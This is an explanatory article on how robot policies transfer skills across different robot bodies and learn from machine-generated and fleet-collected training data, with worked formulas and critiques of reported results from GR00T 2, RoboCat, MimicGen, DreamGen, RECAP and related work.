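Google DeepMind's Motion Transfer is a training method meant to align the movements of different robots so that one network can learn from all of them. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) tested it on three robots: a pair of small tabletop arms called ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms, and the humanoid Apollo. Each robot had to perform tasks for which the training data came only from another robot.

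Models trained on one robot's data did poorly on these tasks. The model trained on all three robots with Motion Transfer did significantly better, and it finished tasks that the others only began. The gain varied with how much data a robot already had. The Franka pair, which had a moderate amount of data, benefited from the other robots' data and improved further with Motion Transfer.

The successor, Gemini Robotics 2, came out in July 2026. One version, On-Device 2, runs on the robot itself and uses the same transfer techniques. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that this version can adapt to a new two-armed body in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Google showed it on robots from Dexmate and Trossen and on the SO101, a small hobbyist arm, all of which differ from its original robots in shape, sensors and number of joints.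 Parada gives no success rates for these robots, so it's unclear how well they worked after those few hours.

### GR00T 2

NVIDIA presented GR00T 2 on November 9, 2026. It combines the separate layers for each body with an idea similar to RoboNet's video prediction. Given recent camera images, an instruction and the robot's current state, it predicts the next few seconds of video and the movements that will produce that video. NVIDIA calls this a world action model. A network that predicts video can learn from ordinary video of people, which shows what happens to a cup after a hand closes around it, even though the video contains no motor commands.

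GR00T 2, which moves skills between robot bodies, was trained on about 436,000 hours of data. According to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), 402,730 of those hours were video from people with head-mounted cameras, 10,184 were recordings of people using a handheld gripper, and 23,500 were teleoperation of robots, including YAM and Franka arms, two kinds of mechanical hand and the Unitree G1. A person was doing the task or steering the robot in every hour of the data, although news reports described robots learning from one another.

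To test whether the human video helped, NVIDIA trained versions of the model with none of it, all of it and amounts in between, keeping the rest of the training the same. It then tried them on 72 tasks with Dexter, a robot with two mechanical hands. Progress on the tasks rose from 50% without the video to 70% with all of it.

*英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports two examples of whole tasks being transferred. After training on recordings of people, Dexter lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet it in 65% of attempts, although nobody had ever steered a robot through the task. A YAM arm assembled a toy truck in 60% of attempts after people had demonstrated the task only with a handheld gripper. Both robots still needed general movement data from their own bodies, as the design of the separate layers would suggest.

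The most widely reported figures come from 50 tasks that the test robots had not practised:

| Demonstrations on the robot, per task | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| One | 71% |
| Five | 95% |

*Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), an article on NVIDIA's own blog, reports that the robots completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once with no demonstrations. Five demonstrations take less than three minutes to record, and the extra training took about half an hour on a single gaming graphics card. Kadam and Parsa's survey had found methods that needed about 50 demonstrations for a new task, about ten times as many.

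But NVIDIA chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already passed 80% after five demonstrations, as Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) notes, so the five-demonstration average could hardly have been below 80%. The 95% measures how well the robots did on tasks they were able to learn, and doesn't show how many new tasks they would fail to learn. The selection probably raises the 40% and 71% too, because it excluded any task the model failed completely. The improvement from no demonstration to one is more trustworthy, since both figures come from the same tasks.

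NVIDIA's five demonstrations and Google's 200 examples also aren't comparable, because NVIDIA's number is for teaching a new task on a robot body the model was already trained on, while Google's is for a new body.

GR00T 2 improves further when a reasoning model supervises it. The reasoning model divides the job into steps, checks the result of each, and chooses what to do next, while GR00T 2 handles the grasping and fitting. Together they assembled a toy aeroplane, a tractor and a car, succeeding in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts at each, compared with 71 to 84 for GR00T 2 alone. When the supervising model marked in the picture where to grip an object and where to put it, success in short tasks that involved moving objects rose from 40% to 92% on the YAM and from 30% to 70% on Dexter. That suggests many of the failures without these marks came from choosing the wrong place to grip or put down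 the object. Checking each step takes time, and in a rubbish-sorting test the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions.

A smaller version, GR00T 2 Turbo, fits on the humanoid's own computer and takes 124 milliseconds per prediction. With it, a humanoid served popcorn in all 48 trials and cleared a table in 93% of trials, but succeeded less than half the time at wiping up a spill with a towel under its foot. NVIDIA's researchers acknowledge that GR00T 2 doesn't yet use touch and sometimes overlooks small errors, such as a screw turned only halfway. Both weaknesses are consistent with the training data, because video of a hand doesn't record how hard it is pressing.

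NVIDIA planned to release the model's weights and its method for moving skills between robots in December 2026. The release would let outside laboratories repeat these tests on tasks they chose themselves, which nobody could do when the results came out.

### Passing on the goal instead of the movement

Another way around the problem is to avoid copying the movement itself. In March 2026, Chongjie Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) and colleagues at other institutions published a method of this kind, called Intention-Aligned Imitation Learning, in the journal Science Robotics. WashU's *Robots learn by imitating other robots* describes it as a way for robots to achieve what their peers intended, even if their bodies differ.

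Ordinary imitation learning needs a direct match between the demonstrator's actions and the learner's, under the same conditions. As *Cross-Robot Behavior Adaptation through Intention Alignment* (2026) explains, this makes it hard to use in a new setting or on a different body. The paper's method describes the purpose of a demonstrated movement in words, and the learner then looks for a movement of its own that serves the same purpose. For instance, a wheeled robot with no arm couldn't copy the joint angles of a robot arm lifting a crate off a path, but it could clear the path by pushing the crate aside.

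The researchers tried this with seven different robots in 30 scenarios, on jobs that took several steps and required cooperation. Stating goals in words also makes it easier to divide the work, because each goal can go to whichever robot can achieve it. Here one robot demonstrates and another learns from it, which is closer to everyday teaching than anything in GR00T 2's training data.

However, the method relies more on the learner. RoboEarth's recipes had also listed steps that each robot carried out in its own way, and they failed when a robot had no code for a step. A stated intention lets the robot choose a different step altogether, but doesn't specify how to perform it. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* makes the same point about high-level matching in general. The receiving robot still has to turn the intention into a safe motion, keep contact with the object, and recover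 if something goes wrong. Written skills have the same advantage and weakness, and in 2026 coding agents transferred some of them from a simulated arm to a different real one.

### Calculating the movement from geometry

Researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, took the opposite approach and kept the movement. EPFL's *How to teach the same skill to different robots* describes their method, Kinematic Intelligence. Software converts a person's demonstration of a task into a general movement strategy, then adapts that strategy to each robot's physical design. The method needs no learned model of the robot. Sthithpragya Gupta, Durgesh Salunkhe and Aude Billard published it in *Science Robotics* in 2026.

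The difficulty they address is that an arm can fail in the middle of a movement even when every point on the path is within its reach. The two-link arm from the beginning of this story shows why. If both links have length L and the elbow is bent by an angle θ, the distance from the base to the hand is

r = 2L · cos(θ/2).

To move the hand outward at speed v, the elbow has to straighten at a rate of

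v / (L · sin(θ/2)).

If each link is 30 centimetres long and the hand moves at 10 centimetres a second, an elbow bent by 90 degrees has to turn at about 27 degrees a second, which is easy. At 5 degrees from straight, it has to turn at about 440 degrees a second, which is faster than most robot arms can move. When the arm is completely straight, the formula divides by zero and no elbow speed will work. Engineers call such a position a singularity. An arm with longer links reaches its singularities at other points in the room, so a path that suits one arm may take another to or near a singularity.

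Kinematic Intelligence maps the regions in which each arm can move safely and fits the demonstrated motion inside them. The researchers found that the possible designs for three-joint arms fall into six classes, so the software can treat a new arm according to its class. An engineer can set up the software from the arm's dimensions and joint limits, without first recording any episodes on the robot.

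C-LEARN had used geometry in a similar way in 2017, when a planner found new joint angles for the humanoid Atlas. The EPFL method goes further by handling each design's limits systematically. It also lets an engineer calculate where an arm will be safe before it moves, whereas nobody can predict GR00T 2's behavior on a new arm without trying it. Robohub's *how to teach the same skill to different robots* quotes the researchers as wanting the user to supply only the idea and the desired behavior. As with C-LEARN, though, geometry can't account for a slippery cup or a stiff cable.

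### When another robot's data does harm

RT-1-X had already shown that pooled data may not help a robot that has plenty of its own. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (early 2026) examined when pooled data makes a robot perform worse. It used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored episodes without making new attempts. Unlike plain imitation, this method can learn from bad episodes, since their rewards mark them as bad. That suits shared datasets, because most robots produce many more poor attempts than good ones. The data covered 16 kinds of robot that walk or otherwise move around.

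They measured each robot's transfer gain, which they defined as its average total reward after training on everyone's data minus its average after training on its own data. A negative gain means that adding the other robots' data lowered the robot's reward.

To find the cause, they looked at how each robot's data changed the shared network. Training adjusts the network in small steps to reduce an error. For robot i, the gradient g_i is the direction in which its error L_i rises fastest, so training moves the network a small distance η the other way. The effect of that step on another robot j is roughly

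change in L_j ≈ −η · (g_i · g_j).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product g_i · g_j is positive and the error falls for both robots. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative, and the step that helps robot i makes robot j worse. The cosine of the angle between the gradients,

C_ij = (g_i · g_j) / (|g_i| · |g_j|),

measures this on a scale from 1 for full agreement to −1 for complete conflict.

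Robots gained from the pool when their gradients agreed with the other robots' gradients and lost when they conflicted. The correlation between agreement and transfer gain was 0.815, so agreement accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in gain between robots. The correlation alone can't prove that agreement causes the gain, but the equation above also predicts this effect.

Conflicts became more common as the researchers added more kinds of robot and as the share of poor episodes grew. The same pattern appeared with a second learning algorithm, so it isn't specific to one method. Pooling is therefore most likely to do harm in a shared store that accepts every kind of robot and lets them upload everything they do, because it will have the widest variety of bodies and mostly mediocre attempts.

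The researchers reduced the conflicts between gradients by sorting the robots into groups with similar bodies and updating the network one group at a time, using the group's combined gradient. The groups depend only on how the robots are built, so an engineer can set them before training starts. This worked better than existing methods that try to resolve conflicts as they arise. It has so far worked for legged movement and similar tasks, and nobody knows whether arms that grasp and assemble things could be grouped as neatly.

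An average over all the robots can hide harm to one of them. If nine robots improve by 10 points each and the tenth loses 40, the average still rises by 5. To find the type that got worse, a company with a mixed fleet would have to compare the shared policy on each type of robot with a policy trained only on that type's data. That would mean training the separate policies that the shared one was supposed to replace.

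## 2022 to 2026: machines that make training data for other machines

Steering a robot by hand produces good training data, but slowly. One person controls one robot in real time, so an hour of recordings takes an hour of work, plus the time spent putting everything back. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* describes Fernando Flores, who works for the San Francisco company Encord and can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. He checks for spills, tips the coffee back into the pot and starts again, hundreds of times. Encord charges up to $1,000 for an hour of training data. At 1,800 working hours a year, the 23,500 hours of teleoperation that went into GR00T 2 would have taken one person 13 years.

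Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues point out in *MimicGen* (2023) that Google spent nearly a year and a half collecting data for RT-1, its 2022 policy for kitchen robots. The finished policy worked in a handful of kitchens. The researchers suspected that much of this kind of data is repetitive, since a person picks up a mug in nearly the same way wherever it stands on the counter.

Researchers have since had machines produce training data in five ways. Robots record their own attempts, software turns a few human demonstrations into many, trained policies teach new ones, video models generate episodes, and language models write the reward functions. All five still need human input, but people no longer have to work an hour for each hour of data.

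### Robots that record their own attempts

Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCat*, trained one policy to control several types of robot arm at Google DeepMind. Its instruction is a picture of the desired result, such as an apple in a bowl. To add a task, the researchers went through four steps:

1. People steered a robot through the task 100 to 1,000 times.
2. The researchers trained a copy of RoboCat on these demonstrations. The copy became good at the new task, though it could get worse at old ones.
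3. The copy practised on real robots and recorded many more episodes.
4. The researchers added the demonstrations and the practice to the existing data and trained the next RoboCat on all of it.

To practise without constant human help, a robot needs automatic success labels and resets. People marked the moment of success in recorded episodes to train a network to recognise it from camera images. The researchers automated resets by pairing tasks that undo each other, so after a robot had put a gear on a peg, its next task was to take the gear off.

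RoboCat could also learn from failures. If an apple meant for a bowl landed beside it, the episode was still a correct example of putting an apple in that spot, so the researchers used the episode's last image as the goal.

Bousmalis and colleagues trained a smaller version of RoboCat twice to measure the effect of the practice. One version learned four new tasks only from human demonstrations, while the other also learned from episodes that robots had recorded by themselves. The second did better on all four. The full-sized RoboCat mostly matched or beat the specialised copies that had produced its data. The project used 36 real robots but showed only one round of practice and retraining, so its results don't show whether a fifth or tenth round would still help. The researchers also note that the robots' own episodes resembled the style of people steering a robot, who often pause.

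RoboCat's robots worked in standard cages on tasks that people had chosen. In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) sent Google's robots around four office buildings to find their own tasks. When a robot stopped at a table, one AI model listed the objects in view, such as a sponge and a snack, and a language model proposed things to do with them. A language model then checked each task and either rejected it or assigned it to a person, a hand-written program for picking things up, or RT-2, a learned policy.

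Both steps followed a list of written rules, which the researchers called a robot constitution. Some rules were adapted from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Others ruled out tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment, or specified that the robot had only one arm. In scenes the researchers had deliberately filled with unsuitable objects, 18% of the tasks proposed without the rules were safe and feasible, compared with 83% when the rules applied at both steps.

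The rules were less reliable at catching unsuitable tasks in ordinary scenes. Of 259 proposed tasks, 31 were unsuitable, and the check caught 17 of them. The other 14 went to human operators, who refused to do them.

One person supervised three to five moving robots, or up to eight that stayed in place. Over seven months, 53 robots recorded about 77,000 episodes:

| What controlled the robot | Episodes | Success rate | Successful episodes, roughly |
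|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written picking program | 73,293 | 21% | 15,400 |
| A person | 3,060 | 82% | 2,500 |
| RT-2, a learned policy | 936 | 4.7% | 44 |

AutoRT is a better example of machines choosing tasks than of machines showing each other how to do them, because nearly all the successful movements came from code that people had written or from people controlling the robots.

The data helped a little. After extra training on it, RT-1 picked up objects at unfamiliar heights in 3 of 24 attempts, up from none, and its success at wiping rose from 1 in 10 to 3 in 10. When the extra training used only the human-steered episodes, RT-1 failed all 24 pick-ups. That suggests the robots' own attempts contributed something, but the numbers are tiny. More recent fleets have learned much more from their own work. For example, *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) updated one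 policy from the successes and failures of 16 robots.

### Turning ten demonstrations into a thousand

MimicGen, from NVIDIA, starts with about ten human demonstrations of a task and cuts each into pieces, one for each object the robot handles. A demonstration of making coffee, for instance, has one piece for grasping the pod and another for putting it into the machine. MimicGen then places the objects somewhere new and shifts each piece of the demonstration to match its object's new position.

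Let the matrix O describe the pod's position and tilt in the original demonstration and O′ its position and tilt in the new scene. If C(t) is where the gripper was at time t, the gripper should now go to

C′(t) = O′ · O⁻¹ · C(t).

O⁻¹ · C(t) is the gripper's position relative to the pod, and multiplying by O′ adjusts it for the pod's new position. If the pod has only moved 15 centimetres to the right, the whole grasping movement shifts by the same amount. The software joins the pieces with straight-line movements, has the robot carry out the result, and keeps the episode only if the task succeeds.

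Mandlekar and colleagues generated more than 50,000 new demonstrations for 18 tasks from about 200 human ones, mostly in simulation. A policy trained on ten human demonstrations of a three-part assembly task succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 82% for one trained on 1,000 generated demonstrations. In most of the tasks they compared, 200 demonstrations generated from ten human ones were about as useful as 200 recorded by a person. Increasing the number of generated demonstrations from 1,000 to 5,000 brought little improvement. The software also adapted demonstrations from one type of robot arm to three others, because it works with gripper positions rather than joint angles.

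On a real arm, the trained policies stacked blocks in 36% of attempts and made coffee in 14%. Both rates were far below those in simulation, but policies trained on only the ten human demonstrations failed every time, even with the objects in a smaller area. The researchers had used longer connecting movements on the real arm for safety, which they suspect were hard to imitate because nothing in the camera images explained them.

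Later versions generated much more data. In 2025, NVIDIA used DexMimicGen, which handles two-armed robots, to help train GR00T N1. It produced 780,000 simulated episodes in 11 hours, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstrations. The method still needs a simulation of the task, a person to specify the task's steps, and objects whose positions the computer can determine. It also can't produce techniques that are missing from the original demonstrations.

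### Policies that teach other policies

A policy that learns by trial and error can find a better technique than its human teachers used. In *RLDG*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Berkeley, used such policies to improve general-purpose models. They first trained a specialist policy for each task with reinforcement learning on a real arm, with people stepping in to help. They then recorded the specialists performing their tasks repeatedly and trained a generalist, such as OpenVLA, to imitate the recordings.

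One task was plugging in a computer connector, which requires accuracy to within a millimetre. After training on 45 of the specialist's episodes, OpenVLA plugged in a VGA connector every time. It needed 300 human demonstrations to do equally well. After training on 150 of the specialist's episodes with three types of connector, it also succeeded every time with a fourth type it had never handled. With human data, its success rate levelled off at 90%, even after 900 demonstrations. No person had to steer the arm through the 45 episodes, but the specialist's own practice took additional robot time.

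To find out why the machine's data was better, the researchers used another task, fitting an object into a matching hole in a board. They kept the situations from the human demonstrations but replaced each human action with the one the specialist would have chosen. This closed most of the gap between the human and machine data. The people had often nudged the object vaguely towards the hole, while the specialist moved it firmly in the right direction.

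The student also outperformed its teacher in unfamiliar conditions. When the researchers changed the object and the background in a task of putting something in a bowl, the specialist succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts and OpenVLA in 10. The specialist had been trained only on its own task, while OpenVLA had already been trained on many others.

Another kind of teacher is a simulated robot that learns to walk using information a real robot can't have, such as the exact slope and slipperiness of the ground. A student then learns to produce the same movements from the imperfect sensor readings that a real robot would get. Researchers normally finish training the teacher before they start on the student, and then throw away all the data the teacher learned from.

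Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learn to Teach*, trained the two together. Each step that the teacher takes in the simulation goes into a shared memory in two forms, the true state s and a noisy reading o. The computer updates the teacher using s, and updates the student to reduce

the difference between π_student(o) and π_teacher(s),

where each π is a policy's chosen action. The teacher then walks on, the memory grows, and the cycle repeats. The student learns from the teacher's experience without having to gather its own.

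But a teacher that can detect a patch of ice may never slip, so the student gets no lesson in recovering from a slip. In the later version of *Learn to Teach*, Wu, Nal and colleagues (2025) let both policies move around the simulation and add to the memory. Georgia Tech (2026) explains that the teacher then also learns from the situations its student gets into, which should make its instruction more useful. The method needed half as many simulated steps as training the two in turn. The teacher existed only in simulation, and the student finished its training there before controlling Digit, a real two-legged robot, on more than 12 kinds of terrain, including gravel, sand, wet grass and stairs. The student had no system for measuring the depth of the ground ahead.

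A machine can also train another by playing against it. According to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026), Skild AI had its S1 model play more than 140 years of simulated football against recent versions of itself. The opponent improved along with the player, so the matches kept getting harder. Skild says the model learned to shield the ball and tackle without separate rewards for either, and that it can control a real humanoid robot in play against people. But S1 had first learned to dribble and kick in drills that used human examples. Skild had also not yet published details of how it moved the policy to a real robot.

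### Video of things that never happened

People have to build simulations, and simulations model cloth and liquids poorly. In *DreamGen*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoided these problems by using AI models that generate video. They first trained such a model on recordings of a robot so that it would show that robot's arms moving correctly. Then they gave it a photograph of a real scene and an instruction such as "pour the water", and it produced a video of the robot doing so.

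A video contains no motor commands, so a second network compared frames and estimated the movements between them, as one of RoboNet's networks had done in 2019. The video and the estimated movements made an artificial episode, which the researchers used to train an ordinary policy.

In the main experiment, people steered a GR1 humanoid in a single location through 2,884 episodes of picking things up and putting them down. The researchers then generated 50 artificial episodes for each of 14 other tasks. A policy trained on the human recordings scored 11.2% on these tasks, partly because it got half a point for picking up a bottle without pouring from it. A policy trained on the artificial episodes scored 43.2%, with results ranging from 95% at watering flowers to 10% at closing a lunchbox. In places where nobody had recorded the robot, the average rose from 0% to 28.5%.

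The artificial episodes also helped when a few real demonstrations of the task were available. Average success rose from 37% to 46.4% on four GR1 tasks and from 21% to 45.5% on two tasks with a cheap hobbyist arm. People still recorded the original data, took the starting photographs and thought up the new tasks, but they didn't have to demonstrate those tasks on a robot.

NVIDIA soon used the method in its own products. It said that artificial data let it develop GR00T N1.5 in 36 hours, when collecting the data by hand would have taken nearly three months. It then built video prediction into the policy itself in GR00T 2. But a generated video only shows what success might plausibly look like, so a lid that comes off easily in the video may stick on the real pot.

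### Language models that write rewards

A good reward for reinforcement learning is hard to write. For opening a door, an engineer might try

R = a · (closeness to the handle) + b · (how far the handle has turned) + c · (how far the door is open),

and then spend days adjusting a, b and c. If a is too large, the robot may learn to rest its hand on the handle and stay there.

*Eureka* (Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to write these formulas. GPT-4 received the simulator's code and a short description of the task, and wrote 16 reward functions as programs. Eureka trained a simulated robot with each one and used a separate measure of success to pick the best. GPT-4 then received a report on how each part of that reward had changed during training, and used it to write 16 improved versions. The process ran for five rounds.

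Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, which involved ten kinds of robot. A simulated hand learned to spin a pen between its fingers through a series of increasingly difficult exercises. A successor, DrEureka (2024), also had the language model decide how much to vary friction and other physical properties in the simulation. A real four-legged robot trained this way could walk on a yoga ball.

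GPT-4 shaped what the robots learned by setting their rewards, but it did not produce their movements. People had written the measure of success used to choose between its attempts. By 2026, coding agents could write that measure too and run the rest of the training.

### Do errors build up?

The main worry about machine-made data is that a learner copies its teacher's errors, adds a few of its own, and passes them all on. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this with language models in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained one model on human text, trained the next on text the first had generated, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later models wrote increasingly repetitive nonsense, which the researchers called model collapse.

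A simple calculation shows why it happens. Suppose people approach a cup from various angles, with variance σ². A computer records n approaches, fits a bell curve to them, and draws n new approaches from the curve for the next learner. A small sample usually misses some of the extremes, so the fitted curve is slightly too narrow on average. After k rounds, the expected variance is

(1 − 1/n)^k · σ².

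With 100 approaches per round, the learner loses 1% of the variance after one round and 63% after a hundred. It loses the unusual approaches, which it may need when something blocks the way, though it doesn't necessarily get worse at the usual one.

This calculation assumes that every round replaces the old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original data and added each round's output to it. They proved that, for a simple kind of model, the error then never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-round value, whereas with replacement it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. RoboCat's researchers also kept their old data.

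Robots also have an advantage over language models that learn from unchecked text, because a program can check whether a robot's attempt worked. If the gear isn't on its peg, the program can throw the episode away. This filtering adds information that the teacher didn't have, since the teacher couldn't tell in advance which attempts would work. In one version of MimicGen's gear-assembly task, only 8.2% of the generated attempts succeeded, but a policy trained on those successes succeeded 76% of the time. Some of that improvement probably came from the policy watching and correcting its movements, which the generator couldn't do.

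The quality of the filter depends on what it checks. MimicGen checked only whether the task had succeeded, so an episode in which the arm hit something on the way could still go into the training data. In *RLDG*, the specialists' reward favored speed as well as success, and they learned to let go of an object as soon as it had cleared the edge of the bowl. This worked for the specialists, but the generalist copied it without their exact timing and sometimes dropped the object too early, so that it bounced out.

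A judge's mistakes also do the most damage where the policy is weakest. Suppose a program accepts every real success but also lets through 5% of failures. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the share of accepted episodes that are really failures is

0.05 · (1 − p) / (p + 0.05 · (1 − p)).

If the policy succeeds 90% of the time, 0.6% of the supposed successes would be failures. That share rises to 10% if the policy succeeds 30% of the time, and to half at RT-2's 4.7% success rate in AutoRT.

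Most of the other methods don't filter by real-world outcomes. Eureka's rewards and Georgia Tech's walking policy passed their tests in simulation first, so a mistake in the simulated physics could get through. DreamGen's artificial episodes have no physical outcome until a robot tries the finished policy. Filtering therefore works well against model collapse when real robots make the attempts, but less well when a computer generates them.

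### What happens when only successes count

Even a perfect judge can distort the data. Imagine a policy that picks up a mug. It succeeds 90% of the time from easy starts, with the mug standing upright, and 30% of the time from hard starts, with the mug on its side. The robot makes 100 attempts from each. That gives 90 easy successes and 30 hard ones, so the easy share of the new data is

90 / (90 + 30) = 75%.

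The robot practised the easy case, an upright mug, and the hard case equally, but the next policy trains on three easy episodes for every hard one. Imitation learning reduces the average error over all episodes, so it gives the upright mug three times as much weight. The 30 hard successes are probably also the mildest of the hard cases, such as mugs whose handles happened to point upward.

The policy may still improve at hard starts, because 30 new examples are better than none. But most of the new data covers what it could already do. In information theory, an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. An easy success carries 0.15 bits and a hard one 1.7, so the filter keeps fewer of the more informative episodes.

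If people keep setting up equal numbers of easy and hard starts, the share stays at 75% for as long as the two success rates stay the same. The distortion grows if the next round takes its starting positions from the filtered data, as a system that generates new scenes from old recordings might. The ratio of easy to hard then triples each time:

| Round | Easy share of the attempts | Easy share of the successes |
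|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 96% |

By the third round, fewer than 4% of the successful episodes show a mug on its side. The overall success rate would hide this problem. Although the policy in this example never improved, the rate would rise from 60% in the first round to 84% in the third because a growing share of the attempts were easy.

Mandlekar and colleagues found this kind of bias in their own data. They divided the objects' possible starting positions into groups and measured what share of the groups appeared among the successful episodes. The share was 98.8% for one coffee-making task but only 43.5% for one version of the three-part assembly, so the policy for that assembly had no examples from more than half of the groups. The bias also affected which techniques appeared in the data. In a gear-assembly task, more than 850 of the 1,000 generated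 episodes came from three of the ten human demonstrations, because the others rarely worked in new positions.

Human data also contains few failures. When a robot arm spills coffee, Flores deletes the recording, so the data the buyer receives has no examples of how to deal with a spill.

One remedy is to collect a fixed number of successes from each kind of start. In the mug example, matching the 90 easy successes would take 300 hard attempts, three times as many as before. Xu and colleagues similarly balanced their data by using an equal number of episodes for each connector. This works only if somebody knows which starts are hard and the policy sometimes succeeds from them. If it always fails from a given start, a person has to demonstrate the task from there or the policy has to learn from its failures. Wang and colleagues favor reinforcement learning for this reason, and some of the newest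 fleets search their stored experience for episodes that address their current failures.

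## 2025 and 2026: fleets that learn while they work

By 2025 many robots ran VLAs that could often finish a job lasting several minutes but failed too often for anyone to rely on them. American and Chinese groups began making these large models reliable with the same kind of loop that Google's two door-opening arms had used in 2016.

Each robot runs the current policy and sends its finished episodes, each with a success label, to a shared buffer. A central computer keeps training the policy on this buffer and sends the new weights back. The robots load them between episodes, so the policy never changes halfway through a task.

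The episodes show situations where the current policy fails, and human demonstrations mostly miss these situations. But a failed episode doesn't contain the right action. A person can supply it, or the computer can estimate it from the outcomes of many episodes or look for a robot that succeeded in a similar situation. Researchers tried all three approaches between November 2025 and October 2026.

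### Practice in rounds, then without a break

In its announcement *π∗0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence compares its training method, RECAP, to learning to assemble boxes. A teacher shows you the technique and corrects you while you try it, and then you practise alone. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe the method in a paper also titled *π∗0.6*.

RECAP uses a second network, the value function, to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain until the task is done. If V is that number with a minus sign, it rises towards 0 as the robot makes progress. For any stretch of N recorded steps, the computer calculates the advantage, which in simplified form is

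A = −N + V(after) − V(before).

Suppose the network predicted 600 more steps at the start of a stretch and 560 after 30 steps. The advantage is then A = −30 − 560 + 600 = 10, so the robot did better than predicted. If the robot had dropped a cup and the prediction had risen to 640 instead, A would be −70. The policy trains on all the recordings, but each example carries a mark showing whether its advantage was high. At work, the robot always receives the "high" mark, so it reproduces the behavior from the better stretches.

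RECAP more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. But RECAP worked in rounds, so the robots got a new version of the model only after they had collected episodes and the researchers had retrained it.

*SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) made the loop continuous. Ten two-armed robots from the Chinese company AgiBot shared one policy. Four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes. People watched and took over when a robot was about to fail, and the central computer trained on these corrections while the robots kept working. New weights reached the robots within seconds or tens of seconds. After three hours, the policy succeeded in 94%, 96% and 98% of trials on the three tasks.

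Corrections were much more useful than extra demonstrations. Starting from a weaker model, another 80 hours of demonstrations raised success at restocking from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of human-in-the-loop correction raised it from 57.1% to 80%. Unlike demonstrations of people doing the job well, the corrections showed how to recover from this particular policy's mistakes.

*SOP* also compared fleets of different sizes on the restocking task. In three hours, one robot reached 80.5%, two reached 88.7% and four reached 92.5%. The time to reach 80% fell from 174 minutes with one robot to 72 with four. *SOP* calls this nearly linear, but four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one. The tests were also fairly close to the training, since about 70% of the test objects had typically appeared in it.

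### Learning from tea, juice and cocktails

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues ran the loop with reinforcement learning, so the policy could learn from failures as well as corrections. Sixteen AgiBot robots shared one policy for eight tasks. Four were shop jobs such as restocking a freezer. The other four were brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, which each took three to five minutes.

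The researchers first trained the policy on 652 hours of stored recordings, about a third of which showed failures. In 188 of those hours, people had deliberately explored mistakes and unusual situations. The fleet then added about 60 robot-hours in a four-hour session, during which people could still step in.

Such mixed data is hard to value. QT-Opt judged an action by the best action available afterwards, but with a fixed store of recordings the network may assign a high value to a movement that no robot ever tried. Averaging over the recorded movements is safer, but it hides good attempts if they are rare. Wang and colleagues chose a point between the two. The target value for a short sequence of actions is

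y = r + γ^H · Quant_τ(V(s′)),

where r is 1 if the task has just succeeded and 0 otherwise, H is the number of steps in the sequence, γ is slightly below 1 so that later success is worth a little less, and s′ is the resulting situation. V(s′) isn't a single number here. It is the spread of values of the movements that robots have recorded in situations like s′, and Quant_τ picks the value that a share τ of them don't exceed.

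Say the buffer holds ten attempts at pouring tea from the same position, seven with a value of 0.2 and three with a value of 0.9. Their average is 0.41, which matches none of them. With τ at 0.8, the formula picks 0.9 and treats the position as good, since robots have succeeded from it several times. With τ at 0.6, it picks 0.2. The system lowers τ when the values are widely spread, because a high value is then more likely to be a fluke.

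To improve the policy, the researchers aim for

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ),

where π_old is the policy that imitates the demonstrations, Q(s, a) is the learned value of action a in situation s, and λ sets how strongly values count. If the old policy is equally likely to make two movements with values of 0.9 and 0.2, and λ is 0.5, the new policy chooses the better one about 80% of the time. A movement the old policy would never make stays at zero probability whatever its value, which keeps the robot close to behavior that people have shown it.

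This VLA, like GR00T N1, builds each action over several rounds of refinement, and working backwards from the value through all of them is slow and unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore used adjoint matching, which gives the network a separate correction for each round.

| Training | Four shop tasks | Four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84% | 68% |
| Demonstrations and human corrections | 96% | 73% |
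| RECAP, two rounds | 95% | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning on stored recordings | 97% | 79% |
| The same, followed by four hours with the fleet | 99% | 91% |

The average over all eight tasks is 95%, but it combines two kinds of score. For the shop tasks, the score is the share of trials that succeeded. For the long tasks, trained evaluators gave each step 1 point, 0.5 (for a small flaw or a single retry) or 0, then averaged the steps. A robot that completed five of six steps but spilled the tea at the end would score 83% despite failing to serve the tea.

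The comparisons between methods are still informative because all the methods were scored the same way. Most of the benefit of working with the fleet came in the long tasks, where a mistake in the second minute may not show up until the fourth. When the researchers replaced the spread of values with a single number, the score on those tasks fell from 91% to 78%. But they didn't vary the number of robots, so the study gives little evidence of how much each robot gained from the others.

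### Collective Experience Learning

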